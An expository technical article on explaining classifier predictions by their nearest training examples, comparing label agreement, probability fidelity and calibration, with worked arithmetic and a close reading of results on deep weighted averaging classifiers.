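# Explaining a Model's Prediction by Its Nearest Training Examples: Fidelity to the Label and to the Probability

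## Nearest-neighbour explanations and how they are checked

A nearest-neighbour explanation accounts for a classifier's output by showing training examples that resemble the input. For example, if a network labels a photograph "cat" with probability 0.93, the explanation consists of the five training images closest to the photograph in the network's internal representation, each with its label: cat, cat, cat, lynx, cat. Someone who knows nothing about neural networks can look at these images and judge whether "cat" seems reasonable, and the lynx is a clue to what the network might have confused the animal with.

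Four of the five nearest training examples are cats, which matches the predicted label. However, the proportion of cats is 0.80, while the network's probability is 0.93, and both may differ from the network's accuracy on similar photographs.

The idea goes back to 1999, when Caruana and colleagues proposed it for a network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. Their method compared a patient's activations in the network's hidden layer with those of every training case and presented the closest cases as the explanation. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, note that the 1999 paper gave no detailed results on how well this worked, and that a Korean group was pairing networks with retrieved cases at about the same time. Their survey found 21 distinct systems of this kind and fewer than five papers with adequate user tests. It also includes a good example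 of how the method can help explain an error. A network misclassified a handwritten 6 as a 0, and the nearest training images looked like 6s but were labelled 0.

### From an image to a vote

A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer turns the previous layer's output into a new list of numbers. The list at a chosen layer is the input's embedding, $f(x)$. Two photographs of the same cat can differ in nearly every pixel and still have similar embeddings in the late layers, so people usually measure distance between late-layer embeddings.

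Someone has to choose the layer and the distance. The usual candidates are Euclidean distance, $\|f(x)-f(x_i)\|_2$, and cosine similarity,

$$\frac{f(x)\cdot f(x_i)}{\|f(x)\|\,\|f(x_i)\|},$$

which ignores the length of the vectors and compares only their direction. The two can rank neighbours differently. For a query at (1, 0), the point (1, 1) is closer than (10, 0) in Euclidean terms, 1 against 9, but (10, 0) points in exactly the query's direction and comes first on cosine. Ghosh, Harikumar and Rana (2025), in *Robust Nearest Neighbour Retrieval Using Targeted Manifold Manipulation*, complain that existing methods leave both choices to hand-tuning. They add that when two training images lie at almost the same distance from the query, a tiny change to the query can swap their order. So "the five nearest neighbours" always means nearest at some layer under some distance, and the same goes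 for any agreement figure computed from them.

The simplest way to get a prediction out of the neighbours is to count labels. Write $N_k(x)$ for the $k$ nearest training examples, $y_i$ for the label of example $i$, and $w_i$ for its weight. The score for label $c$ is

$$q(c\mid x)=\frac{\sum_{i\in N_k(x)} w_i\,\mathbb{1}[y_i=c]}{\sum_{i\in N_k(x)} w_i},$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With every $w_i=1$ this is the vote share, 0.80 for "cat" in the example. Distance-weighted voting gives closer neighbours more say, for instance with $w_i$ equal to one over the distance. *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks* (2026) uses both kinds of vote as a point of comparison, and searches over values of $k$ from 5 to 25.

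The weighting can change both the score and the predicted label. Suppose the four cats lie at distances 1, 2, 2 and 4, and the lynx at 4. Inverse-distance weights are then 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and "cat" gets 0.90. If the lynx and the closest cat swap distances, the plain vote share for "cat" is still 0.80, but its weighted score drops to 0.60. With steeper weights of $\exp(-d^2)$ for distance $d$, the lynx then has 91% of the weight, and the predicted label changes to "lynx".

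The network got its 0.93 by a different route. It computes one score per class, $z = Wf(x)+b$, where training has fixed the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$, and then applies the softmax function:

$$p(c\mid x)=\frac{\exp(z_c)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}.$$

Scores of 4.0 for cat, 1.1 for lynx and 0 for dog give probabilities of 0.93, 0.05 and 0.02. This calculation uses no training images. We learn $W$, $b$ and $f$ from the training set, but the network would run exactly the same if we then deleted that set. For models like this, Card, Zhang and Smith (2019), in *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers*, call looking at nearest neighbours "only an approximation". Their own classifier replaces the softmax with a weighted sum over training labels.

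### Label, probability, outcome

A nearest-neighbour explanation can be checked in three ways: whether the neighbours give the same label as the full model, whether they give the same probability, and whether the neighbours' probability matches how often the label is right. These checks are easy to confuse, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

Label agreement is the easiest to measure. Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, define it for a single neighbour as the fraction of test inputs whose closest training example has the label the network predicts. With more neighbours, the label with the most votes replaces the single neighbour's label. In the cat example, the labels agree.

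Probability fidelity is stricter than label fidelity. The neighbours' 0.80 differs from the network's 0.93 by 0.13, and one can average such gaps over a test set. Distillation, which trains a "student" network to imitate a "teacher", raises the same measurement problem. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) reports label agreement together with the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_c p(c)\log\big(p(c)/q(c)\big)$, where $p$ is the teacher's distribution and $q$ the student's. This measure covers every class, but it can be infinite when $q$ is a raw vote share. None of the five neighbours is a dog, so "dog" has $q=0$ while the softmax gives it 0.02, and the divergence is infinite. With more than five classes this happens on every input, since five neighbours cannot cover them all and a softmax never outputs an exact zero. One has to add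 a small count to each class first or use plain differences instead.

Calibration is the match between probabilities and outcomes, and it cannot be checked on a single photograph. One has to collect all the inputs on which four of five neighbours voted for the winning label and see whether that label was right on 80% of them.

A set of neighbours cannot be both faithful to a model's probabilities and well calibrated if the model itself is miscalibrated. Suppose a network gives a probability of 0.93 to the labels it predicts for a group of images, but only 80% of those labels are correct. Neighbours that reproduce the 0.93 are as overconfident as the network. To be well calibrated, they would have to give 0.80 for the same label, which would no longer match the network's probability.

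### Measuring calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, state the ideal as follows: for every value $p$, the predictions made with confidence $p$ are correct with probability $p$. Of 100 predictions at 0.8, 80 should be right. A finite test set rarely contains many predictions at exactly the same confidence, so the usual summary, expected calibration error (ECE), groups them into bins. For $n$ predictions in bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$,

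$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|,$$

where acc is the share of correct predictions in the bin and conf the mean confidence. Here is a made-up test set of 100 predictions:

| Confidence | Predictions | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 20 | 0.55 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 30 | 0.70 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
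| 0.8 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.94 | 43 | 0.86 | 0.08 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.07, or 7%.

The lowest bin adds nothing to the ECE, but its predictions may still be miscalibrated. Its 20 predictions could be ten at confidence 0.50 with seven correct, and ten at 0.60 with four correct. Each half is off by 0.20 in opposite directions, so the errors cancel. Splitting the bin would raise the ECE to 0.11. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) proves that, in general, binning can only lower the apparent error. Very narrow bins don't solve this, because each holds so few predictions that its accuracy is mostly noise.

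Bins are harder to choose for vote shares, because with five neighbours the winning share can only be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports a similar problem with GPT-5.2, a language model whose stated confidences bunched at values like 90, 95 and 100. Going from 10 bins to 20 changed the ECE by up to about 13% of its value. For an unweighted vote, the problem is easy to avoid by giving each possible share its own bin.

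Full models can be overconfident or underconfident. Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 16.53% for an overconfident 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that current models tend toward underconfidence on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and that the more accurate models were often worse calibrated. For example, ConvNeXt reached 86.2% accuracy with an ECE of 9.4%, while a Vision Transformer reached 81.8% with an ECE of 3.8%. So when the neighbours' probability is lower than the network's, it may be correcting overconfidence, or it may be adding to underconfidence.

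Guo and colleagues also show that a network's calibration can change while its predicted labels stay the same. Their correction, temperature scaling, divides all of a network's scores $z$ by one positive constant fitted on held-out data. It cut the ECE of the CIFAR-100 network from 16.53% to 1.26%. The network still predicts the same label for every input, because dividing every score by the same positive number leaves the largest score the largest.

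### What accuracy implies about agreement

The neighbour vote and the network can be equally accurate against the true labels and still disagree with each other, so matching accuracies do not establish label agreement. Suppose both are 90% accurate on 100 images, so that each makes ten errors. They agree on every image if they give the same wrong labels to the same ten images, but they disagree on 20 if their errors fall on different images.

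In general, two classifiers with accuracies $a$ and $b$ are both right on at least a fraction $a+b-1$ of the inputs, so they disagree on at most $2-a-b$. They also disagree on at least $|a-b|$, because on at least that fraction one is right and the other is wrong. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) gives the corresponding limits for how often two observers are both right or both wrong. Two classifiers can agree on the label less often than that, since they may choose different labels when both are wrong.

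Two models can be equally accurate and still behave differently, which is a current problem in model compression. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) studies language models before and after quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision. In its example, a model scores 75% both times, although 15% of the questions have gone from right to wrong and another 15% from wrong to right. The two versions are both right on only 60% of the questions, and they differ on at least 30%. If each version scored 60%, the share that both get right could be anywhere from 20% to 60%.

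High accuracy raises the minimum possible agreement between two classifiers. If each is 99% accurate, they must agree on at least 98% of inputs, however they work internally, so a high agreement rate on an easy dataset is weak evidence that they work alike. Stanton and colleagues give the example of three independently trained models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The weakest can agree with the strongest on at most 60% of inputs, while the middle one must agree with it on at least 70%, but this does not make the middle one a better copy.

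### Agreement compared with what?

An agreement rate therefore needs a baseline, and the crudest is the share of the commonest class. If a screening model outputs "healthy" for 90% of patients, a rule that ignores the patient and always answers "healthy" has 90% label agreement with it. Cohen's kappa, which *A Re-analysis of Repeatability and Reproducibility in the Ames-USDOE-FBI Study* (2022) applies to forensic examiners, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

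$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed}-\text{expected}}{1-\text{expected}}.$$

The constant rule has a kappa of zero. Suppose the neighbour vote, like the model, predicts "healthy" for 90% of patients, and the two agree on 95% of patients. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is 0.72. On a task with ten equally common classes, the same 95% agreement gives a kappa of 0.94.

Some systems guarantee that the neighbours' labels match the network's prediction. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (Ford and Keane, 2025) builds on a system in which the network predicts first and the retrieval step then searches only among training images of the predicted class. All the neighbours therefore carry the network's label, and a label agreement of 100% is uninformative. The explanation can still be useful. Ford and Keane showed 98 people handwritten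 digits in the Kannada script, each with three neighbours, and asked them to rate how correct the network's label was on a five-point scale. With neighbours chosen by ordinary proximity, the average rating was 2.83 for the network's mistakes and 4.35 for its correct answers. Neighbours chosen to be typical of the predicted class lowered the rating of mistakes to 2.49 and left the rating of correct answers almost unchanged.

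Correcting for common classes does not remove the effect of accuracy on agreement. Two observers who are each right 95% of the time, independently of one another, are right or wrong together on 90.5% of items (*More Accurate, Less Human*, 2026). To remove this effect, one can compute kappa on whether each prediction is right or wrong, instead of on the labels, or check whether the neighbours lead to the same wrong label on inputs the network gets wrong. Stanton and colleagues control for accuracy more directly by training a second student on an independent teacher and measuring how well it matches the first teacher. If it does about as well as the first student, the match comes from general competence. The equivalent for neighbours would be to retrieve them in the embedding of a separately trained network.

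A perfect score is probably too much to expect. When Stanton and colleagues trained a network to copy another with the same architecture on CIFAR-100, the two networks' labels agreed far less than 99% of the time, even with extra training images. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also found copies that did not fully agree with the originals.

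## Deep weighted averaging classifiers: predictions as a sum over training examples

Card and colleagues introduced the deep weighted averaging classifier (DWAC) in a 2018 preprint and presented it at the FAT* conference in 2019. It computes every probability from the labels of its training examples, so unlike an ordinary network, it still requires its training set after training. The nearest neighbours of an input are the largest terms in the sum that produces the output. Showing only five of them drops the rest of the sum, and one can measure how often that changes the label.

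### How the model works

The sum comes from Nadaraya–Watson regression, a method from 1964 that predicts a value by averaging the known values at other points, giving closer points more weight. It works badly on raw images or text, because in thousands of dimensions almost nothing is close to anything else. Card and colleagues therefore first use a network to reduce each input to a short vector.

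The network computes an embedding $h = Wf(x)+b$. This has the same form as the class scores of a softmax network, except that $h$ can have any length. Each training example $i$ has an embedding $h_i$ of its own and gets a Gaussian weight that depends on its distance from the input:

$$w_i(x)=\exp\!\big(-\|h-h_i\|_2^2\big).$$

The probability of a label is its share of the total weight. This is the weighted vote $q(c\mid x)$ from the previous section, except that the sums run over the whole training set instead of the $k$ nearest examples.

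Suppose the training set consists of two cats at distances 0.5 and 1.0 from the input and a lynx at 1.5. Their weights are 0.78, 0.37 and 0.11, and "cat" gets a probability of 0.92.

Kernel methods usually have a width parameter that controls how fast the weight falls with distance. Card and colleagues fix it because the network can get the same effect by scaling its embeddings. Doubling all the distances in the example raises the probability of "cat" from 0.92 to above 0.999.

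Summing over the whole training set at every training step would be too slow, so training uses minibatches, small random groups of examples. The model predicts each example's label from the other members of its batch. The sum excludes the example itself, which lies at distance zero and would add the correct label with the maximum weight of 1. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, which is lower when the network places examples with the same label close together. After training, the model stores the embeddings of all the training examples and uses all of them in each prediction. Each training epoch (one pass through the data) took about 50% longer than for the softmax network.

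The complete explanation of a DWAC prediction is the list of training examples with their labels and weights. It is exact because the model computes its probability by adding up this list. As Card and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't explain why the network put two images close together. The list is also far too long to read, since the CIFAR-10 model sums over 45,000 images. Cutting it to a readable length makes the explanation approximate.

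### Accuracy and calibration of the full model

Card and colleagues compared DWACs with softmax networks of the same size on nine datasets. Three are tabular (census records, forest map data, and loans), two contain small images, and four contain text. The figures are averages over five training runs. The calibration error is similar to ECE but uses bins adapted to the data.

| Dataset | Classes | Examples | Accuracy, softmax | Accuracy, DWAC | Calibration error, softmax | Calibration error, DWAC |
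|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 2 | 45,000 | 0.851 | 0.850 | 0.012 | 0.018 |
| Covertype | 7 | 581,000 | 0.774 | 0.760 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| Lending Club | 2 | 626,000 | 0.956 | 0.955 | 0.007 | 0.014 |
| Fashion MNIST | 10 | 60,000 | 0.928 | 0.927 | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 60,000 | 0.898 | 0.897 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Subjectivity | 2 | 10,000 | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.020 | 0.023 |
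| Stack Overflow | 20 | 20,000 | 0.869 | 0.866 | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| IMDB | 2 | 50,000 | 0.905 | 0.904 | 0.029 | 0.024 |
| Amazon | 5 | 190,000 | 0.740 | 0.738 | 0.008 | 0.004 |

The DWAC is about as accurate as the softmax network on every dataset except Covertype, where its accuracy is 1.4 points lower. The calibration results are mixed. The DWAC is worse calibrated on all three tabular datasets, with twice the softmax network's calibration error on Covertype and Lending Club, but even there the error is at most 1.4%.

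These networks were small, even for 2018. The tabular models had hidden layers of 32 and 8 units, the Fashion MNIST model had two convolutional layers, and the text models had a single convolutional layer with attention on top of ready-made word vectors. The largest was an 18-layer network for CIFAR-10, which fell somewhat short of its usual accuracy. Both kinds of model were well calibrated from the start, unlike the deep network in which Guo and colleagues found an ECE of 16.53%. So top-k neighbours that reproduced a DWAC's probabilities would also give well-calibrated probabilities.

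### How often a few neighbours give the same label

To test shortened explanations, Card and colleagues recomputed each prediction from only the k closest training examples and counted how often the most probable label stayed the same:

| Dataset, from highest to lowest agreement | 1 neighbour | 5 neighbours | 10 neighbours | 100 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjectivity | 98% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
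| CIFAR-10 | 96% | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| Lending Club | 96% | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| IMDB | 95% | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| Fashion MNIST | 95% | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Adult Income | 85% | 91% | 93% | 96% |
| Stack Overflow | 81% | 84% | 85% | 89% |
| Amazon | 78% | 87% | 90% | 94% |
| Covertype | 76% | 77% | 77% | 83% |

On CIFAR-10, the label of the single nearest photograph matches the full model's prediction 96% of the time, and using the nearest 100 of the 45,000 photographs raises this to 99%. Five neighbours reach at least 97% agreement on five of the nine datasets. On Covertype, however, one neighbour gives the full model's label only 76% of the time, and 100 neighbours only 83%. On Stack Overflow, agreement rises from 81% to 89%.

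The figures are impressively high, but the paper gives little to compare them with. Most importantly, it omits a softmax baseline. Card and colleagues had trained a softmax network on every dataset and could have retrieved neighbours in its embedding and measured agreement the same way. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether building the prediction out of training examples makes the nearest ones more faithful than they would be in an ordinary network.

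The agreement figures also don't account for common classes. About three quarters of the people in Adult Income earn $50,000 or less. If the full model and the nearest neighbour both predict the lower bracket 76% of the time, they would agree 64% of the time by chance, and the observed 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.59. At k=100 the kappa would be 0.89.

The agreement table has no error bars and doesn't include the accuracy of the top-k neighbours against the true labels. The agreement rate limits how far that accuracy can be from the full model's. On CIFAR-10, 4% disagreement means the two accuracies differ by at most four points, so the nearest neighbour must be right between about 86% and 94% of the time. On Covertype, the same reasoning gives a range from 52% to 100%, which is nearly useless and doesn't show whether the neighbours are more or less accurate than the full model.

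They could well be better. Boström (2023), in *Example-Based Explanations of Random Forest Predictions*, studied another model that is exactly a weighted sum over training labels. A random forest averages many decision trees. Each tree sorts the input into a group of training examples and predicts from their labels, so every training example ends up with a definite weight in the forest's output. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a forest of 500 trees used 5,847 training images per prediction on average. Boström then kept only the images with the most weight and rescaled their weights to sum to one:

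| Images kept | Share of total weight | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 0.861 |
| 5 | 2.9% | 0.952 |
| 10 | 4.8% | 0.974 |
| 100 | 21.7% | 0.984 |
| All | 100% | 0.972 |

Predictions from ten images with less than 5% of the weight were slightly more accurate than the whole forest's, and predictions from 100 images were 1.2 points more accurate. The 100-image sum must therefore disagree with the forest on at least 1.2% of digits. Boström uses the shortened sum itself as the model. Its explanation is then short and exact, but it explains a different predictor from the original forest.

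### What might separate CIFAR-10 from Covertype

Card and colleagues don't explain why agreement is so much lower on some datasets, so what follows is conjecture.

The differences in agreement may come from the full model's accuracy, which has a correlation of 0.92 with agreement at k=1 across the nine datasets. This would make sense if accurate models pull each class into a tight cluster, because the nearest example and the thousand after it would then all have the same label. But accuracy can't explain all of the differences, since the CIFAR-10 and Stack Overflow models are only three points apart in accuracy (0.897 and 0.866) and fifteen points apart in agreement.

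The size of the training set doesn't explain much either. A hundred neighbours are only about 0.02% of the examples in the full sum on Covertype, but they are an even smaller share on Lending Club, where agreement at k=100 is 99%. Lending Club has only two classes to Covertype's seven, which may help, though agreement is also good on CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST, which each have ten.

How agreement grows with k is more informative. Suppose that around some input, 70% of the training examples have the label the full model predicts, all with similar weights. A single neighbour then matches the model 70% of the time, a majority of five matches it 84% of the time, and a majority of 100 practically always does. Agreement on Amazon follows roughly this pattern, rising from 78% to 87%, 90% and 94%. The model there predicts a review's star rating. When Card and colleagues plotted a two-dimensional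 version of the embedding, the reviews ran gradually from one star to five. Three-star and four-star reviews are presumably mixed together, so the label of the closest one is partly luck.

Covertype doesn't fit that pattern, since going from one neighbour to ten raises agreement by only one point. If the nearest examples were a random mix, ten should do clearly better than one. More likely, on many inputs the ten nearest examples mostly agree with each other, but a much larger number of examples slightly further away outweighs them. This can happen easily in a DWAC, where a hundred examples at distance 2 have a combined weight of 1.83, while one at distance zero has a weight of 1.

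Minibatch training may encourage this. A random batch from about 470,000 examples almost never contains an input's nearest neighbours, so the network learns to predict from examples at moderate distances. The loss doesn't require the closest examples to have the right label. The same is true for Lending Club, so this could be at most part of the explanation.

Stack Overflow seems to fall in between. The inputs are question titles, and many are trivial to classify because they contain the name of the category, such as "drupal". Others are very vague. In one of the paper's examples, a title about saving data from an "editable division" belongs to the category Ajax, but the closest training title is about passing data from a workspace to a function and is labelled Matlab. With twenty categories and no informative words in the title, even a hundred neighbours may not give the same label as the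 full sum.

One could test these guesses by plotting label agreement against the full model's confidence. If mixed neighbourhoods are the cause, the disagreements should occur mostly where the full model is unsure. If distant examples outweigh a consistent group of near ones, some disagreements should also occur where it is confident.

### Agreement without a guarantee

Despite the high agreement, the nearest few examples do not hold most of the weight for most test inputs. Card and colleagues measured how many of the nearest examples must be included before the label is certain, meaning that the remaining examples could not change it whatever their labels. They found that most test inputs needed "a substantial proportion" of the training examples, but gave no figure.

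*ProtoAttend* (Arık and Pfister, 2019) describes a related model that also bases its decision on a weighted combination of training examples, but it learns the weights through attention (a learned measure of relevance) and averages the examples' vectors instead of their labels. With ordinary softmax attention, it took 317 of 32,768 candidate examples to reach half of the total weight for a typical CIFAR-10 decision, and 1,898 to reach 95%. On the census income data, it took 12,419 of 15,360 candidates to reach 95%.

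The weight can be concentrated on fewer examples. Arık and Pfister replaced the softmax with a function that sets most weights to exactly zero, and added a penalty for using many examples. The number of examples needed to make up 95% of the weight then fell to 4 on CIFAR-10 and 7 on the income data. Accuracy dropped from 91.69% to 91.26% on CIFAR-10 and from 85.64% to 85.41% on the income data. A DWAC has no such penalty, and its Gaussian weights never reach zero, so its high agreement at k=5 depends on whether the distant examples happen to support the same label or cancel out.

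### An expectation about probabilities

Card and colleagues write that they would not expect a small set of training examples to provide "a well-calibrated probability". They argue that it could still be a reasonable explanation of the predicted label, provided that the small set and the full model usually agree on that label. Their conclusion calls a small subset a "high-fidelity approximation", but they measured agreement only on labels, so the evidence supports that phrase for labels but not for probabilities.

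Their own tables show that their expectation is right at k=1. A single neighbour has all of the remaining weight, so its label gets a probability of 1 on every input. The calibration error then equals the neighbour's error rate, which on CIFAR-10 is between about 6% and 14% by the limits above, compared with a calibration error of 0.9% for the full model. For k=5 and above, the tables don't determine whether the expectation holds.

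Theory gives a reason to expect poor probability estimates from small sets of examples. *Taking a Step Back with KCal* (2022), a paper on kernel-based calibration, proves under standard smoothness assumptions that class probabilities computed in this way converge to the true frequencies as the number of examples per class grows. With few examples, a narrow kernel makes the estimate noisy and a wide one makes it biased. However, the proof concerns a growing sample, while a DWAC explanation takes the closest few examples from a sample that stays large.

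Two of the paper's examples from Adult Income show another way a short list can mislead. For a 31-year-old transport worker, the five nearest people all earn $50,000 or less, and each has a weight of 0.999, which means they are very close to him in the embedding. For a 30-year-old woman with capital gains of $99,999, the five nearest people all earn more than $50,000, but their weights run from 0.88 down to 0.46. In both cases, one class has all five votes and all of the five neighbors' weight. Dividing by the total weight removes the information that the second person has no close match in the training data. Card and colleagues use the undivided weights for a separate credibility score.

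### Later measurements

No one appears to have repeated the agreement table with larger networks, or to have measured a DWAC's calibration as k shrinks. The closest later test is in *Calibrated neighborhood aware confidence measure for deep metric learning* (Karpusha, Yun and Fehervari, 2020). It used networks trained to place images of the same class close together, and tested them on classes absent from training by comparing images with a labelled support set. Its confidence score is the DWAC formula, except that the sum runs over only the k nearest images and the squared distance is divided by a constant $T$, chosen after training to best fit the labels.

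They compared this with the plain vote share on four collections of photographs: birds, cars, products and clothes. The vote share had an ECE of 9.2%, 10.0%, 24.4% and 32.5%, respectively. The Gaussian score had an ECE of 2.4%, 1.5%, 2.2% and 0.3%, and its accuracy was equal or up to 1.4 points higher. Weights that fall linearly with distance did not reliably help, and on birds they raised the ECE to over 20%. The Gaussian score kept its advantage when the test images were blurred or otherwise corrupted, with an average ECE of at most 3.0%.

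The vote share may do poorly on products and clothes simply because some classes have too few images. The product collection has only 2 to 12 images per class. If a class has three images in the support set and k is 10, its vote share can't exceed 0.3, even when the prediction is obviously right. A Gaussian weight can reduce the influence of the seven neighbours from other classes to almost nothing.

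These results support Card and colleagues' expectation for raw vote shares, and they suggest that a single fitted constant can correct much of the miscalibration. They don't establish whether the same is true of a DWAC. Karpusha and colleagues plot accuracy, but not ECE, against $k$, so we don't know how small $k$ can get before calibration suffers. They also don't compare their results with the full sum, or separate the effect of dropping distant examples from the effect of choosing $T$. In a DWAC, the scale of the embedding is already tuned for the sum over all training examples, and it may be wrong for a sum over only five.

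Arık and Pfister's results suggest that very short lists of examples make confidence less useful. Their confidence score is the share of weight on examples with the predicted label, and they use it to decide when the model should decline to answer. They found that the version with many examples suited this better than the sparse version, because fewer examples leave less room to gain accuracy by reducing coverage. With two or three examples, most inputs get a confidence of 1.

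Other successors have concentrated on accuracy. *Revisiting Nearest Neighbor for Tabular Data* (2024) modernised an older method, neighbourhood components analysis, and found that it often beat both tree-based models and other deep networks on tabular data, for which the DWAC had used its smallest networks. *Run Like a Neural Network, Explain Like k-Nearest Neighbor* (2025) describes a network that adds up the activations of stored training cases, and tests whether it remains accurate. *A Flexible Nadaraya-Watson Head Can Offer Explainable and Calibrated Classification* (Wang and Sabuncu, 2022) did measure calibration in a nearly identical model with larger networks, but that model uses the same small support sets for every input instead of the input's nearest neighbours.

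The missing experiment would take little work, because Card, Zhang and Smith have published code that trains both the DWAC and the softmax networks on the paper's datasets. It would only require keeping the probabilities from the top-k neighbours as well as the labels, and computing the calibration error at each k.

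## Why a few neighbours can settle a label but not a probability

We can predict some of that experiment's results with arithmetic. Using only the k nearest examples to explain a prediction discards the weight of all the others and leaves only k labels to average. Both changes usually distort the probability more than the label, because the label changes only if the error is large enough to give another class the highest probability.

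### Dropped weight

In a model like the DWAC, the tail weight $T$ is the share of the total weight that belongs to examples outside the top k. Let $q(c)$ be the probability of class $c$ computed from the top-k neighbours alone, and $r(c)$ the probability computed from the tail alone. Splitting the full sum into these two parts gives

$$p(c)=(1-T)\,q(c)+T\,r(c),$$

so the error from using only the neighbours is $q(c)-p(c)=T\,\big(q(c)-r(c)\big)$. Since $q$ and $r$ both lie between 0 and 1, the error is at most $T$. It reaches $T$ only if the neighbours and the tail disagree completely. If they have the same mix of labels, it is zero, however large $T$ is.

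The label depends on the margin $m$, which is the lead of the neighbours' most probable class over the runner-up. The worst possible tail consists entirely of examples of the runner-up. The leading class then has probability $(1-T)q_1$ and the runner-up has $(1-T)q_2+T$, so the label is certain whenever

$$(1-T)\,m>T.$$

Suppose the five nearest neighbours are all cats and $T=0.4$. The margin is 1 and 0.6 is greater than 0.4, so the full model must also predict "cat". Its probability for "cat" could be anything from 0.6, if the tail contains no cats, to 1, if the tail contains only cats. The probability computed from the neighbours alone is 1 in every case.

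With $T=0.6$ the range widens to between 0.4 and 1, so the label is no longer guaranteed. It may still be "cat", because "lynx" replaces it only if the lynxes' share of the tail's weight is at least 67 percentage points higher than the cats' share.

Less tail weight can overturn a closer vote, because the condition is equivalent to $T<m/(1+m)$. With equal weights, a 5–0 vote is safe up to a tail weight of 0.5, a 4–1 vote up to 0.375, and a 3–2 vote only up to 0.167. This is why Card and colleagues needed so many training examples before most labels were certain.

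The guarantee can fail badly even when the neighbours are an excellent guide to the model's output. Each CIFAR-10 class has about 4,500 images in the DWAC's training set. If the network packs a class into one tight cluster and an input lands in its middle, the five nearest neighbours account for only about 0.1% of the weight. But the rest of the cluster has the same label, so those five would still give the DWAC's label and almost exactly its probability.

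A more typical tail might contain the classes in roughly the same proportions as the whole training set. With two equally common classes, the full probability is then $(1-T)q+T/2$. The tail pulls the probability toward one half but never past it, so the label stays the same. If five neighbours are unanimous and $T=0.9$, the neighbours alone give 100% and the full model gives 55%.

Unequal class sizes remove this protection. If 75% of the training examples are "healthy" and an input's five nearest neighbours are all "ill", the tail alone gives "healthy" a probability of $0.75T$. If $T$ is above two thirds, this probability exceeds one half and the label changes to "healthy". This may partly explain the low agreement on Covertype, where two of the seven classes make up about 85% of the examples.

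In *On Bias, Variance, 0/1—Loss, and the Curse-of-Dimensionality*, Friedman (1997) analysed the same kind of pull toward the overall class shares in nearest-neighbour estimates themselves, caused by averaging over too wide an area. Friedman concluded that such methods "generally provide very poor probability estimates" but often predict labels better than more sophisticated methods.

An ordinary softmax network has no tail weight because it doesn't sum over training examples. The remaining problems affect its neighbours as much as they affect a DWAC's.

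### Five labels are a small sample

Suppose an input is a cat with true probability $p$, and each of its $k$ neighbours is independently a cat with the same probability. The vote share for "cat" then has mean $p$ and variance $p(1-p)/k$, and it can take only $k+1$ values. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) includes a ten-neighbour vote among its test classifiers because such a model can output only 11 different probabilities.

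For $p=0.8$, the binomial distribution gives:

| Neighbours | Majority are cats | All are cats | Standard deviation of vote share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 0.40 |
| 5 | 94% | 33% | 0.18 |
| 11 | 99% | 9% | 0.12 |
| 25 | 99.96% | 0.4% | 0.08 |

With five neighbours, the majority picks the more probable label about 94% of the time. But about a third of the time the neighbours are unanimous and the vote share is 100%, when the right figure is 80%. (The 94% is agreement with the best possible prediction. The animal itself is a cat only 80% of the time, so the majority matches the true label on about 77% of inputs.)

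As neighbours are added, the error in the vote share shrinks more slowly than the chance of a wrong majority. Halving the standard deviation of the vote share takes four times as many neighbours, while the chance of a wrong majority falls roughly exponentially with their number. At $p=0.8$, seven neighbours are enough for the majority to pick the better label at least 95% of the time, but it takes about 250 for the vote share to fall within 0.05 of 0.8 that often.

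Chen and Shah (2018), in *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction*, prove a general version of this. If the neighbours are close enough to the input, then

$$k\ge\frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{4}{\delta}$$

of them are sufficient to estimate the probability within $\varepsilon$, with a failure chance of at most $\delta$. For an error of 0.05 and a failure chance of 5%, this comes to about 3,500 neighbours. The label requires only that the estimate fall on the correct side of one half. At a true probability of 0.8, any error below 0.3 will do, and the requirement drops to about 100. These numbers are much higher than 250 and 7 because the theorem covers unfavourable cases, but the ratio between them is about the same.

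A few neighbours settle the label reliably only when one class is clearly more probable. At $p=0.55$, a majority vote of five neighbours picks the more probable label just 59% of the time. These mistakes reduce accuracy only slightly, since the other label is almost as likely to be correct, but each one still counts as a label disagreement.

### What a unanimous vote is worth

*A Bayesian reassessment of nearest-neighbour classification* (2008) calls the original k-nearest-neighbour method "merely an allocation technique that does not account for uncertainty". Turning the neighbours' votes into probabilities requires an extra assumption about how $p$ varies between inputs.

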